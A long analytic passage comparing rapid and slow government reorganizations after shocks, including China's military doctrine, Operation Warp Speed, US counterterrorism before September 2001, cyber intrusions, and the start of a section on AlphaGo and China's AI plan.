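Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces seldom transform their own doctrine in peacetime, because they value independence and predictable routines. Major change is more likely when civilian leaders step in after a defeat or in response to a growing threat.

Stephen Rosen disagreed in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He thought peacetime change came from respected senior officers who developed a new idea of how to win and then created a path to promotion for younger officers who practised it. Such a change takes as long as those younger officers need to reach high rank.

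In Fravel's theory, a country with outdated forces has reason to respond when a war between other countries shows that the way wars are fought has changed, even if it faces no direct threat. For China to respond, the party's leaders must also be united enough to leave strategy to the generals. If they are divided, the army gets drawn into their quarrels.

Posen's theory explains the 1993 guidelines poorly. Chinese leaders considered their regional surroundings the safest since 1949, and officers did most of the work on the new strategy. Jiang, a civilian, asked for new guidelines in late 1992, but the General Staff had already raised the issue, and his speech was based on Zhang's report. The theory also has trouble explaining why China did not change its strategy to meet the Soviet threat until 1980, even though that threat had been clear since 1969 and the Soviet Union deployed almost fifty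 divisions along China's northern border. The response to the Belgrade bombing fits the theory better, because an apparent attack led the civilian leader to demand action, though he left the choice of weapons largely to the military.

Rosen was right that senior officers matter, since Liu Huaqing and Zhang Wannian played leading parts in 1993. There is less evidence of new paths to promotion. Ground-force officers continued to dominate the high command, and the commanders of the other services did not all have seats on the Central Military Commission until September 2004. The PLA was slow to put its new strategy into practice, as we would expect if promotion matters as much as Rosen thought.

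Fravel gives the best explanation of the delay before 1993. The PLA had drawn its main lessons from the Gulf War in 1991, but it adopted the new strategy only after the party had settled its dispute, and then within three months. The officers may simply have needed two years to study the war, but the General Staff's early reports make this less likely.

The Chinese cases are still a weak test of Fravel's theory because he used them to develop it, and he concedes that party unity is hard to measure. He also identifies an exception in 1964, when Mao imposed a new strategy on the army mainly to attack his opponents over economic policy. The theory is about strategy rather than weapons, so it does not explain the 995 project. The wars in Kosovo and Iraq led only to a 2004 change in strategy that Fravel considers minor.

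### Why the reorganization took until 2015

| Response to the Gulf War | Date | Time since the ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| Study of the war | March 1991 | Days |
| New strategic guidelines | January 1993 | Under 2 years |
| New training programme | December 1995 | Nearly 5 years |
| New operations regulations | January 1999 | Nearly 8 years |
| Joint theatre commands announced | November 2015 | Almost 25 years |

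The PLA needed commanders who could direct land, sea and air forces together, but it kept seven military regions dominated by the ground forces. China cut 700,000 troops in two rounds, in 1997 and 2003, taking the largest share from the ground forces, but the cuts did not create a joint command system. Reorganization was politically harder than adopting a new strategy had been in 1993, because the strategy needed agreement among only a few dozen senior people, while a reorganization threatened the posts and powers of far more.

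The attempt to reform weapons buying met strong resistance. In 1998 the PLA created a General Armament Department and gave it the main authority over procurement, which the PLA had previously shared with a state commission that represented the arms industry. The industry resisted, and the department took years to establish control. The navy, air force and missile force also kept their own procurement offices. In 2014 General Zhang Youxia, then in charge of weapons development, complained that institutions had replaced money and technology as the main obstacle.

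Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012, had the authority and the interest to push a reorganization through. By Cheung's count, Xi had taken part in 36 publicly reported events on defence science, technology and industry by the end of 2016, and his predecessors had visited far fewer defence sites. In December 2013 Xi said the PLA had explored joint command without solving its fundamental problems. The reforms announced in November 2015 replaced the seven military regions with five theatre commands and split four powerful general departments into 15 smaller bodies. They also gave the ground forces a separate headquarters for the first time and cut another 300,000 troops.

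Fravel finds no significant change in warfare between 2004 and 2014 that would explain why China revised its military guidelines in 2014. He thinks it did so mainly to justify the reorganization its leaders wanted. China had also changed its doctrine in 1993, but it did not reorganize the military until long afterward.

The 1993 guidelines came just within the two-year limit for a rapid response, but the joint commands came more than two decades after it. Leaders can announce a doctrine long before their forces can carry it out, so the date of a new strategy is a poor guide to when the forces changed. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows when the 995 project's steering committee first met, so the project's speed cannot be measured.

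## How Operation Warp Speed mobilized the state without a new agency

Operation Warp Speed was a temporary partnership between two US departments that helped companies develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. It used staff, money and legal powers that the government already had, and almost nobody lost their post. China's joint commands, by contrast, had taken more than two decades to set up, partly because so many officers stood to lose their posts.

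Researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed about 18 weeks later, on 15 May, which is roughly as long as ARPA took after Sputnik. The starting date is debatable, because a pandemic has no single day of shock. Measured from Trump's declaration of a national emergency on 13 March, the setup took nine weeks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first vaccine for emergency use on 11 December, and vaccinations began three days later. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), this was considerably faster than any earlier vaccine development in the United States.

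### Two departments and two leaders

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Defense Department worked together on Operation Warp Speed under a memorandum of understanding, without a new statute. KFF's *President Trump Discusses U.S. Efforts To Develop COVID-19 Vaccine* summarizes the announcement that Moncef Slaoui, a former executive of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, would be chief adviser and General Gustave Perna, who ran the Army's supply command, would be chief operating officer.

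According to an interview carried by 1619 Education, Slaoui asked the two secretaries and Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law and adviser, whether anyone would interfere before he accepted, and was satisfied with the answer.

Bloomberg Law's *Trump Introduces ‘Warp Speed’ Leaders to Hasten Covid-19 Vaccine* (2020) reports that Trump compared the programme to the Manhattan Project. Both pursued several methods in parallel, but Warp Speed was public from the start, and private companies owned most of the technology.

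HHS had the vaccine expertise. The Defense Department had experience buying and moving goods on a large scale, and it signed most of the production contracts on HHS's behalf. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had built the bomb factories, oversaw the expansion of vaccine plants. Programme officials also asked for 16 defence staff to work in quality control at two plants until the operators could hire their own people. They had the State Department speed up visas for foreign technicians.

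Congress provided the money before the programme was organized, passing four emergency spending laws by late April 2020. CDC's *Operation Warp Speed*, testimony from July 2020, says these laws provided resources, authorities and flexibility. The programme's leaders therefore did not have to wait for Congress, unlike the planners of NASA and Homeland Security.

### What the programme inherited

Peter Marks of the FDA and Robert Kadlec of HHS sketched Operation Warp Speed in April 2020, after the pandemic had begun, but most of its parts already existed.

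HHS already had an office to support drugs and vaccines for emergencies, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress created in 2006. HHS had made awards to Janssen (part of Johnson & Johnson), Moderna and Sanofi in March and April 2020, before Warp Speed existed.

The science behind the vaccines predated Warp Speed. Moderna's vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that gives cells the instructions for making a protein, in this case one from the virus. In October 2013 DARPA, the agency that began as ARPA, awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop the technology, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). Research on two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had shown that the spike protein on the virus's surface was a promising target for a vaccine. Janssen had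 used its method for an Ebola vaccine, and Sanofi had used its own for influenza. The National Institutes of Health could also use its networks of HIV and influenza researchers to test COVID-19 vaccines.

### Paying for factories before the results

Companies normally develop a vaccine in sequence, because each stage is expensive and shows whether the next is worth paying for. Under Warp Speed, they kept the stages but overlapped them, combining some trial phases and starting large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running. HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* argues that this increased the financial risk but not the risk to patients. That is broadly right about manufacturing, since the government could throw away doses of a failed vaccine. The FDA still required a large trial, but the first two vaccines had about two months of safety monitoring after the second dose, which was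 too short to show long-term effects.

Slaoui and his colleague Matthew Hepburn set out their strategy in *Developing safe and effective COVID vaccines* (2020). gutsandgrowth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy* quotes their plan to back two vaccines on each of four platforms, or underlying technologies. A candidate needed promising early data, a good chance of entering large trials between July and November 2020, and a process that could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The government eventually announced six candidates on three platforms.

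The table shows the first production award to each company, all for 100 million doses. The amounts come from GAO.

| Company | Platform | First production award | US emergency authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Harmless carrier virus | $1 billion | 27 February 2021 |
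| AstraZeneca | Harmless carrier virus | $1.2 billion | None |
| Novavax | Purified protein | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| Sanofi, with GSK | Purified protein | $1.8 billion | None |

Pfizer took no government money to develop its vaccine. The government promised to pay $19.50 a dose on delivery, and only if the FDA authorized the vaccine, so taxpayers would have owed nothing if it had failed.

Moderna was a smaller company and needed cash earlier. It received $430 million for development in April, and the August contract paid it in instalments for reaching milestones, without requiring authorization. The price was $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if the FDA authorized the vaccine by the end of January 2021, which it did. Adding the bonus and spreading the development money over the first 100 million doses brings the cost to $19.55 a dose, almost the same as Pfizer's price. The comparison is rough,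 since the development money also helped produce later doses, but it suggests the main difference between the two deals was who would lose money if the vaccine failed.

In return for taking more risk, the government got more control. The five companies that accepted development money let officials into their factories. Their contracts also required them to license the vaccine to another manufacturer if they abandoned it or went bankrupt. The licensing requirement would not have helped if a company had run into production problems or raised its prices later. Officials relied on competition between the companies to limit prices.

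By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion, $8.8 billion of it through "other transaction agreements", which let the parties negotiate terms outside the usual federal procurement rules. The total had reached at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021.

Operation Warp Speed also used the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the government give a contract a priority rating. Suppliers must fill rated orders before unrated ones. This mattered because supplies were delayed, and one factory was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to be ready to ship within a week. By December 2020, officials had put ratings on 18 supply contracts. Because a rating does not increase the supply of filters or chemicals, other customers may have to wait longer.

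### The value of six attempts

If each of six candidates independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that all six fail is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 per cent.

Assuming independence is generous, because each platform had two candidates and a flaw in the platform could make both fail. If both vaccines on a platform always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only three attempts, and the chance of at least one success falls to 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent.

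All six also had the same target, the spike protein. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that this target is wrong and every candidate fails. If each candidate still has a 30 per cent chance overall, its chance when the target is right must be 37.5 per cent. The chance of at least one success is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.625⁶), or 75 per cent.

| Assumption | At least one succeeds | At least two succeed |
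|---|---|---|
| All six independent | 88% | 58% |
| Both candidates on a platform share the same fate | 66% | 66% |
| 20% chance that the shared target is wrong | 75% | 58% |
| All six share the same fate | 30% | 30% |

The last column matters because one successful vaccine would not have been enough. The goal was 300 million doses, and 100 million doses of a two-dose vaccine protect only 50 million people. Correlation between vaccines that share a platform is not always harmful on this measure, because a platform that works supplies two vaccines at once.

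Vaccine candidates that used the same technology had similar outcomes. Both mRNA vaccines showed about 95 per cent efficacy in their trials. In the spring of 2021, regulators linked both carrier-virus vaccines to a similar rare clotting disorder, and US health agencies recommended a pause in the use of Janssen's.

The government backed two vaccines that never received US authorization, but funding extra candidates was worth the cost if it shortened the crisis even slightly. The $20 billion was about 1 per cent of the more than $2 trillion in emergency aid that Congress had approved in March 2020 alone.

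It is harder to say how much sooner the vaccines arrived because of Warp Speed. Pfizer's came first without federal development money, so a large company could evidently develop one without it, although a guaranteed $1.95 billion order made the investment safer. The case that Warp Speed saved time is stronger for Moderna, which depended on the government for money and part of the research.

### Testing and distribution

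The government did much worse at testing for the virus. In February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent laboratories a test with a faulty component, and FDA rules kept most of them from using their own tests until the end of the month. The country had relied on a single test design when it most needed to find early cases.

Warp Speed had trouble with distribution. In May 2020 Slaoui predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of the year, which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses.

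Many of those doses also took too long to reach people. In June 2020, HHS had promised to build distribution plans and infrastructure before any vaccine was approved. In September, GAO was still asking for a national plan with a timetable and clear responsibilities. Associations representing state officials told GAO that when the vaccines arrived, the officials often did not know how many doses they would get, or when.

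The programme's leaders could direct manufacturers through contracts, but they relied on 64 state, territorial and city health programmes and thousands of clinics and pharmacies to give the injections. The arrangement between two federal departments gave them no authority over these bodies. Delivery still improved quickly, and by 27 March 2021 providers had given 147.8 million of the 180.6 million doses distributed.

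### Britain's Vaccine Taskforce

Britain independently arrived at a similar design. In April 2020 the government set up a Vaccine Taskforce inside its business department. In May it appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, to lead the Taskforce and report directly to the prime minister. The Taskforce ordered more than 350 million doses of seven vaccines of four types, for a population of about 67 million.

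Britain was a smaller customer with less vaccine manufacturing at home, so it competed by deciding early and helping companies run trials, including through a national register of volunteers. Its regulator authorized the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the FDA.

Britain also distributed vaccines slightly faster than the United States. By late March 2021 it had given about 0.50 doses per person, compared with about 0.45. Its lead in first doses was much larger, with about 45 per cent of its population having received one, compared with 28 per cent of Americans. The National Health Service, with its central patient records, probably helped, but Britain had also chosen to delay second doses for up to 12 weeks so that more people could have a first one. Only about 5 per cent of its population had received both doses, while 15 per cent of Americans were fully vaccinated.

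Britain's Vaccine Taskforce was also temporary, and in 2022 the government divided its work between a health agency and an office for the life sciences industry. That year the government also sold an unfinished public vaccine factory, but it signed a ten-year agreement with Moderna to research and make mRNA vaccines in Britain.

### After the programme closed

The Biden administration dropped the name Operation Warp Speed on 20 January 2021 but kept the partnership and most of its structure. The Defense Department handed its share of the work to HHS at the end of that year. The programme was easy to close because its staff already had permanent employers, but closing it left no agency responsible for defending what Warp Speed had built.

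Trump once called mRNA vaccines a "modern-day miracle", according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025). In his second term, his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cut funding for them. In May 2025 HHS cancelled a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August HHS announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and start no new ones. HHS let a few final-stage contracts finish and did not change mRNA work elsewhere in the department.

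Kennedy said the data showed that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. This is misleading because, although protection against infection weakened as the virus changed, protection against severe illness lasted better. Rick Bright, a former BARDA director who had clashed with the first Trump administration, warned in KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity* that no other country would rescue an unprepared United States. Countries that made their own vaccines received the first doses in the last pandemic.

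An international coalition replaced a small part of the money, offering Moderna up to $54.3 million for a late-stage trial of the bird flu vaccine (Bloomberg Government, *Moderna Gets Bird Flu Shot Funding After HHS Ends Contract*, 2025).

Federal policy on mRNA vaccines was inconsistent in 2026. The FDA at first refused to review Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu, then took it to an advisory panel in June (Alvarado 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*). That month the administration also awarded Pfizer contracts worth about $1.24 billion for updated COVID-19 vaccines (Kyrylenko 2026, *CDC Awards Pfizer $1.24 Billion for Updated Covid Vaccines*). By August the FDA had approved the first mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu. Jeff Coller, an RNA specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told Live Science that he did not see the approval as a change in the administration's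 position (*The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine*).

The government was therefore still buying and approving mRNA vaccines while BARDA had stopped funding new ones. Local preparedness had also shrunk. *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026) reports that states and communities had lost $11.4 billion in pandemic response funds since January 2025. Companies can still make mRNA vaccines, but Warp Speed has ended and much of the public funding for the technology's next uses is gone. In another pandemic, officials would have to rebuild some of the research contracts and local capacity that were already in place when Warp Speed began in 2020.

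## Why some shocks changed little, and which conditions separate the cases

Identifying the conditions that lead to rapid reorganization requires comparing the shocks that produced it with those that changed little, because a condition present in every success may be just as common in the other cases. Most of the rapid reorganizations described so far followed events that everyone knew about, but the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center was also front-page news, and the US government reorganized very little in response.

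Social scientists call choosing cases by the outcome they are supposed to explain "selecting on the dependent variable", and they consider it a mistake. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes tested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed each time. *Thinking Clearly with Data* (de Mesquita and Fowler 2021) makes the same point in a chapter titled "Correlation Requires Variation".

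### Attacks before September 2001

The 1993 World Trade Center bomb killed six people and injured more than a thousand. Within days the FBI had traced the van that carried it and arrested the man who rented it, because he kept asking for his $400 deposit back. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves*, this success made the danger harder to recognize. The legal process focused on whether the defendants were guilty and ended once that was decided, so evidence pointing to a training camp near the Afghan border attracted little notice.

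President Clinton did not issue a general directive on terrorism until June 1995, 28 months after the World Trade Center bombing. By then a cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and American extremists had bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City. Visa checks changed sooner. Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric whom the FBI arrested over a related plot, had entered and left the country almost at will, which was an obvious failure. The State Department reformed its watch list, and in 1993 Congress let it keep visa fees to help pay for border security.

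On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 220 people, 12 of them Americans. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and a factory in Sudan. Richard Clarke, the White House coordinator for counterterrorism, wanted the strikes to begin a long campaign and drew up a plan for repeated strikes, covert action, diplomacy and attacks on al-Qaeda's finances. The 9/11 Commission found that Clinton's senior advisers never adopted the plan and could barely remember it. Pentagon officials wrote a broader strategy and warned that "horrific attacks" might one day force the department to act without a plan. Their paper went no higher than an under secretary's deputy, who later did not recall seeing it.

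The proposals for safer embassies did better. Review boards under Admiral William Crowe asked for about $1.4 billion a year for ten years and a single senior officer responsible for security, according to the USIS Washington File's *Executive Summary of Accountability Review Boards Report* (1999). Congress had already approved more than $1 billion in emergency funds, and late in 1999 it passed a law setting a minimum distance between new embassies and the street. Changing how the State Department worked was harder. POGO's *Watchdog Reports Security Weaknesses at State Department* notes that the recommendations after the 2012 attack in Benghazi, Libya, were nearly identical to those of 1998.

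On 12 October 2000 two al-Qaeda members steered a boat full of explosives into the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen and killed 17 of its crew. Clarke reported within a month that the evidence against al-Qaeda "has web feet, flies, and quacks". But according to the 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* (2004), the CIA still had no definitive answer in late December about who had directed the attack. Clinton told the commission that he could not strike or issue an ultimatum until the CIA or FBI was willing to publicly blame bin Laden. He had done neither when he left office in January 2001.

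Officials who treat an attack as a gap in ship security will mostly change ship security rather than reorganize more widely. The DoD USS Cole Commission (2001), which reported 89 days after the attack on the Cole, described a "seam" in the protection of forces in transit. Most of its proposals dealt with guards, training and intelligence for those forces. Only one would have created a new centre of authority, an assistant secretary of defense to oversee work against terrorism.

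Before September 2001, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* found no major national poll that asked about terrorism in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001. The commission concluded that the threat "had not yet become compelling".

The government also divided the evidence among different offices. Prosecutors handled the 1993 bombing, the State Department reviewed its embassies and the Pentagon reviewed its ships. *Implementing Change* (Zegart, 2011) repeats a hypothetical example by Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond in which the way analysts are grouped can determine whether a warning reaches the president. Nine analysts each watch one type of terrorist group in one region, and five are worried. A bureau chief warns the director only if at least two of the bureau's three analysts are worried, and the director warns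 the president only if at least two of the three bureau chiefs give a warning. If each bureau covers a region, all three analysts in one region may be worried but only one in each of the others, so the president hears nothing. If each bureau covers a type of group instead, two bureaus can each have two worried analysts, and the warning reaches the president.

Many reforms were proposed in these years, but most of the 340 recommendations that Zegart counted led to nothing. Her critics doubt that this was always a failure. *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* objects that she assumes new threats require reorganization, and argues that the agencies gave accurate strategic warning of the terrorist danger. On that view, what was missing was a decision to act on the warning.

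### Two cyber intrusions and a missile test

On 4 June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, disclosed that intruders had taken data on about 4.2 million current and former employees. It later found a second theft, from its background investigation records, that affected 21.5 million people. The agency's director stepped down, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015).

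The Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, called China the "leading suspect" in the OPM hack a day after the head of the National Security Agency had warned against assuming that China was responsible (Defense One's *China Is the Leading Suspect in OPM Hack, US Says* (2015)). The Obama administration then decided not to blame China publicly. It did not want to reveal its evidence, and officials regarded the theft of government data as ordinary espionage, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Roll Call's *U.S. Likely Won't Publicly Blame China for OPM Hack* (2015).

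The OPM breach did lead to a small reorganization. On 22 January 2016, 232 days after the disclosure, the White House announced the National Background Investigations Bureau. Nextgov's *White House announces new agency to handle federal background checks* (2016) explains that the bureau would absorb the OPM office that already did about 95 per cent of federal background checks, while the Defense Department would run its computer systems. The bureau opened within OPM that October. President Trump ordered its transfer to the Defense Department in April 2019, and OPM (2019) announced on 1 October that the move was complete, more than four years after the breach was disclosed.

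The SolarWinds breach became public on 13 December 2020. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's network software. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the intruders then broke into nine federal agencies. A private security company, FireEye, discovered the operation after the government had missed it for months. President Biden's executive order of 12 May 2021 set stricter rules for agencies and their software suppliers and created a board to review major incidents, but it left most authority over federal networks where it was. Congress had created the post of National Cyber Director on 1 January 2021, but a commission had proposed it the previous March, and both houses had passed the bill before the breach came to light.

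China's hypersonic missile test had even less effect. The *Financial Times* reported on 16 October 2021 that China had tested a very fast, manoeuvrable weapon that could evade American missile defences. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it was "very close" to a Sputnik moment (Axios, *Top general*, 2021). According to Janes, his remark was the Pentagon's first official acknowledgement of the test. A week later Milley qualified the comparison, saying that Sputnik had been new in 1957, whereas the United States had been developing hypersonic weapons for years (Bertuca, *Milley says China's 'very significant' hypersonic test creates 'strategic instability'*, 2021).

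His distinction is weaker than it sounds, because the United States had also been working on satellites for years before Sputnik. Later in 1957 its own attempt to launch one failed on television, and powerful people in both parties wanted a new organization. In 2021 nobody with comparable power demanded one, and no new agency or command followed.

### Two reforms that came years later

In April 1980 American forces tried to rescue the hostages held at the US embassy in Tehran. Three Navy helicopters broke down, the commander called off the mission, and eight men died in an accident at the desert landing site. The services had been working with unfamiliar partners, and the failure was obvious to everyone. By December the Pentagon had created a joint command for special operations. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 6* says the failure demonstrated the need for more robust forces.

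Wider reform took until October 1986, when the Goldwater-Nichols Act strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the commanders in the field. The Act also required officers to serve outside their own service before promotion to high rank. The 9/11 Commission credits this requirement with loosening officers' loyalty to their own service. A failed operation in 1980 gave the reformers a good example, but there was no agreed design for these changes yet, and they had to spend years persuading Congress. The chairman, General David Jones, published his proposals only in 1982, and the Navy and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger resisted them.

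The United States took longer to reorganize after China's anti-satellite test. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile, showing that it could threaten the satellites on which American forces relied. A commission had suggested in 2001 that the United States might eventually need a separate space corps. The Air Force opposed the idea when the House took it up in 2017, but President Trump adopted it in 2018, and Congress created the Space Force in December 2019. Almost 13 years and many other developments in space separated the test from the new service, so the test can explain little about the timing.

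Delays like these also outlast the people who might push a reform through. Zegart puts the median tenure of a Senate-confirmed cabinet secretary at 3.3 years.

### Every case against six conditions

The table codes each case as Y (yes), P (partly) or N (no) on six conditions:

- Public: the public learned of the event within about a month.
- Cause: officials soon agreed on what had happened and who or what was responsible.
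- Failure: an existing body had visibly failed or was visibly inadequate.
- Plan: someone had drafted a design before the shock. P means that only principles or parts of it existed.
- Leader: a person able to order the change, or to push it through, backed it within two years.
- Means: leaders could make the change with money and legal authority they already had. P means they could start part of it.

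Some shocks have two rows because they led to changes at very different speeds. The missile gap has no row because it was a series of estimates, not a single event. A change counts as "rapid" only if it met the two-year limit and either moved substantial authority, staff or money or changed doctrine. Some of the orders listed for the slower cases covered only part of the change.

| Shock and change | Public | Cause | Failure | Plan | Leader | Means | Days to first order | Days to statute | Result |
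|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUD Report, 1941: Manhattan Project | N | P | N | P | Y | Y | About 85 | About 1,840 | Rapid |
| Pearl Harbor, 1941: wartime commands | Y | Y | Y | P | Y | Y | About 90 | 11 | Rapid |
| Invasion of South Korea, 1950: rearmament | Y | Y | P | P | Y | P | 96 | 94 | Rapid |
| Sputnik, 1957: ARPA | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | 126 | 131 | Rapid |
| Sputnik, 1957: NASA | Y | Y | Y | P | Y | N | None | 298 | Rapid |
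| Gulf War, 1991: Chinese doctrine | Y | Y | P | P | Y | Y | 685 | Not needed | Rapid |
| Belgrade bombing, 1999: Chinese weapons | Y | Y | P | P | Y | Y | Unknown | Not needed | Probably rapid |
| September 11, 2001: Homeland Security | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | P | 27 | 440 | Rapid |
| COVID-19, 2020: Operation Warp Speed | Y | Y | Y | P | Y | Y | 63 | Not needed | Rapid |
| Pearl Harbor, 1941: National Security Act | Y | Y | Y | P | N | N | About 1,500 | 2,057 | Late |
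| Soviet atomic test, 1949: rearmament | Y | Y | P | N | N | N | None before Korea | None before Korea | Little |
| Iran rescue, 1980: command reform | Y | Y | Y | N | N | P | About 240 | About 2,350 | Late |
| Gulf War, 1991: Chinese joint commands | Y | Y | P | N | N | Y | About 9,000 | Not needed | Late |
| World Trade Center, 1993 | Y | Y | P | N | N | P | About 840 | None | Little |
| Embassy bombings, 1998 | Y | Y | P | P | N | P | None | 479, buildings only | Little |
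| USS Cole, 2000 | Y | N | P | P | N | P | None | None | Little |
| September 11, 2001: intelligence director | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | P | 504 | 1,193 | Late |
| Anti-satellite test, 2007: Space Force | Y | Y | N | P | N | P | Over 4,000 | About 4,720 | Late |
| OPM breach, 2015 | Y | P | Y | N | P | Y | 485, at opening | None | Little |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | 150 | None | Little |
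| Hypersonic test, 2021 | Y | Y | P | N | N | Y | None | None | Little |

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary if rapid reorganization never happens without it, so a single case among the nine rapid rows that lacked the condition would refute this. It is sufficient if rapid reorganization always follows when it is present, so a single Y among the other 12 rows would refute that.

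| Condition | Fully met, 9 rapid rows | Fully met, 12 other rows | At least partly met, 9 rapid rows | At least partly met, 12 other rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Cause | 8 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Failure | 5 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Plan | 1 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Leader | 9 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Means | 6 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

Publicity was neither necessary nor sufficient for rapid reorganization. The Manhattan Project was secret, and all 12 of the slower or smaller cases received publicity. A clear cause might be necessary in a weak sense, because every rapid case had a cause that was at least partly clear, but so did nearly all the others. Uncertainty about who was responsible helped prevent a response to the Cole attack. But quickly catching the culprits after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing had much the same effect, because it made the existing system look adequate.

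Visible failure only slightly distinguishes the rapid cases from the others. Of the nine rapid cases, only Homeland Security had a complete plan, but eight had at least part of one, compared with half of the other cases. This supports a looser version of Kingdon's account, in which officials need some tested parts or principles beforehand, though ARPA apparently had neither.

Having money and authority already available affects how quickly change happens more than whether it happens. Leaders who already had both usually issued their first order within about four months; the Chinese guidelines of 1993 were the exception. NASA and Homeland Security required new laws and took longer, but both still met the two-year limit.

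A leader's backing is the only condition fully present in every rapid case, and it was fully present in just one of the others. Pearl Harbor, the Gulf War and the September 11 attacks give some further evidence that it matters, because each led to one rapid change and one late one. Publicity, cause and visible failure were the same for both changes in each pair, so they cannot explain the difference in speed, but the leader's position differed every time. President Bush, for example, came to support the Department of Homeland Security within nine months but dropped the plan to strengthen the director of central intelligence.

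Presidential backing did not guarantee reorganization. Biden acted on SolarWinds and all six conditions were present, yet the government transferred little authority. One possible reason is that the breach was espionage and did no visible physical harm, which would make severity a seventh condition. Severity alone is not enough either, as the delay in reorganizing after Pearl Harbor shows.

### How much depends on the coding

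The count overstates the evidence that leaders matter, because it is easy to find a committed leader once a reorganization has happened. Some of the evidence avoids this problem, such as Truman's statements against higher defence spending before the Korean War. But a leader's support often results from the shock and from political competition. Bush still opposed a new department in October 2001, so a prediction based on his position then would have been wrong.

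Small changes in the definitions also change the results. If Biden's order counts as a rapid reorganization, a leader's full backing becomes both necessary and sufficient in this table. If ARPA and NASA share a row, every rapid case has at least part of a plan. *Insights and Pitfalls* notes that debates about selection bias in case studies often get stuck on how to define the outcome and which cases to compare, and both problems arise here.

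The table has 21 rows but only 17 shocks, and some of these are connected. Officials who had seen the embassy bombings and the Cole attack also responded to September 11, so an event coded as "little" may have helped make a later change possible. Philip Zelikow, who directed the 9/11 Commission's staff, thinks this is normal, writing in *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004* (2012) that "large organizational change in the United States occurs in evolutions, not revolutions." The two-year limit hides change that builds up this slowly.

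There are also too few cases to test combinations of conditions. Six conditions with two possible values each would produce 64 combinations, three times the number of cases. The cases where little changed are not a random sample either. People remember the attacks of 1993, 1998 and 2000 largely because of what happened in 2001, and shocks that led to nothing have mostly been forgotten.

Eighteen of the table's 21 rows are American and three are Chinese. Money and legal authority may therefore matter in these rows partly because the US Congress can delay or block a president. China's leaders needed no statute to create joint commands, but those commands took longer than any other change in the table.

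## What governments did after AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1

A Sputnik moment is an event said to convince a country that a rival has overtaken it in an important technology. People have applied the phrase to AlphaGo's victories at Go in 2016 and 2017, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Governments acted after all three, but it is harder to show that these events caused them to act.

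### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. More than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, a Chinese teenager and the best player in the world. China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July, 492 days after the first match and 54 days after Ke's last game. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

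In *Excerpt*, from his 2018 book on AI, the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee says AlphaGo's victories became China's Sputnik moment and set off an AI fever there "overnight". He notes that the Chinese government released its national AI plan less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat. Lee invests in Chinese AI companies, so he had an interest in promoting this account, though he admits that the excitement didn't quite match the American reaction to Sputnik.

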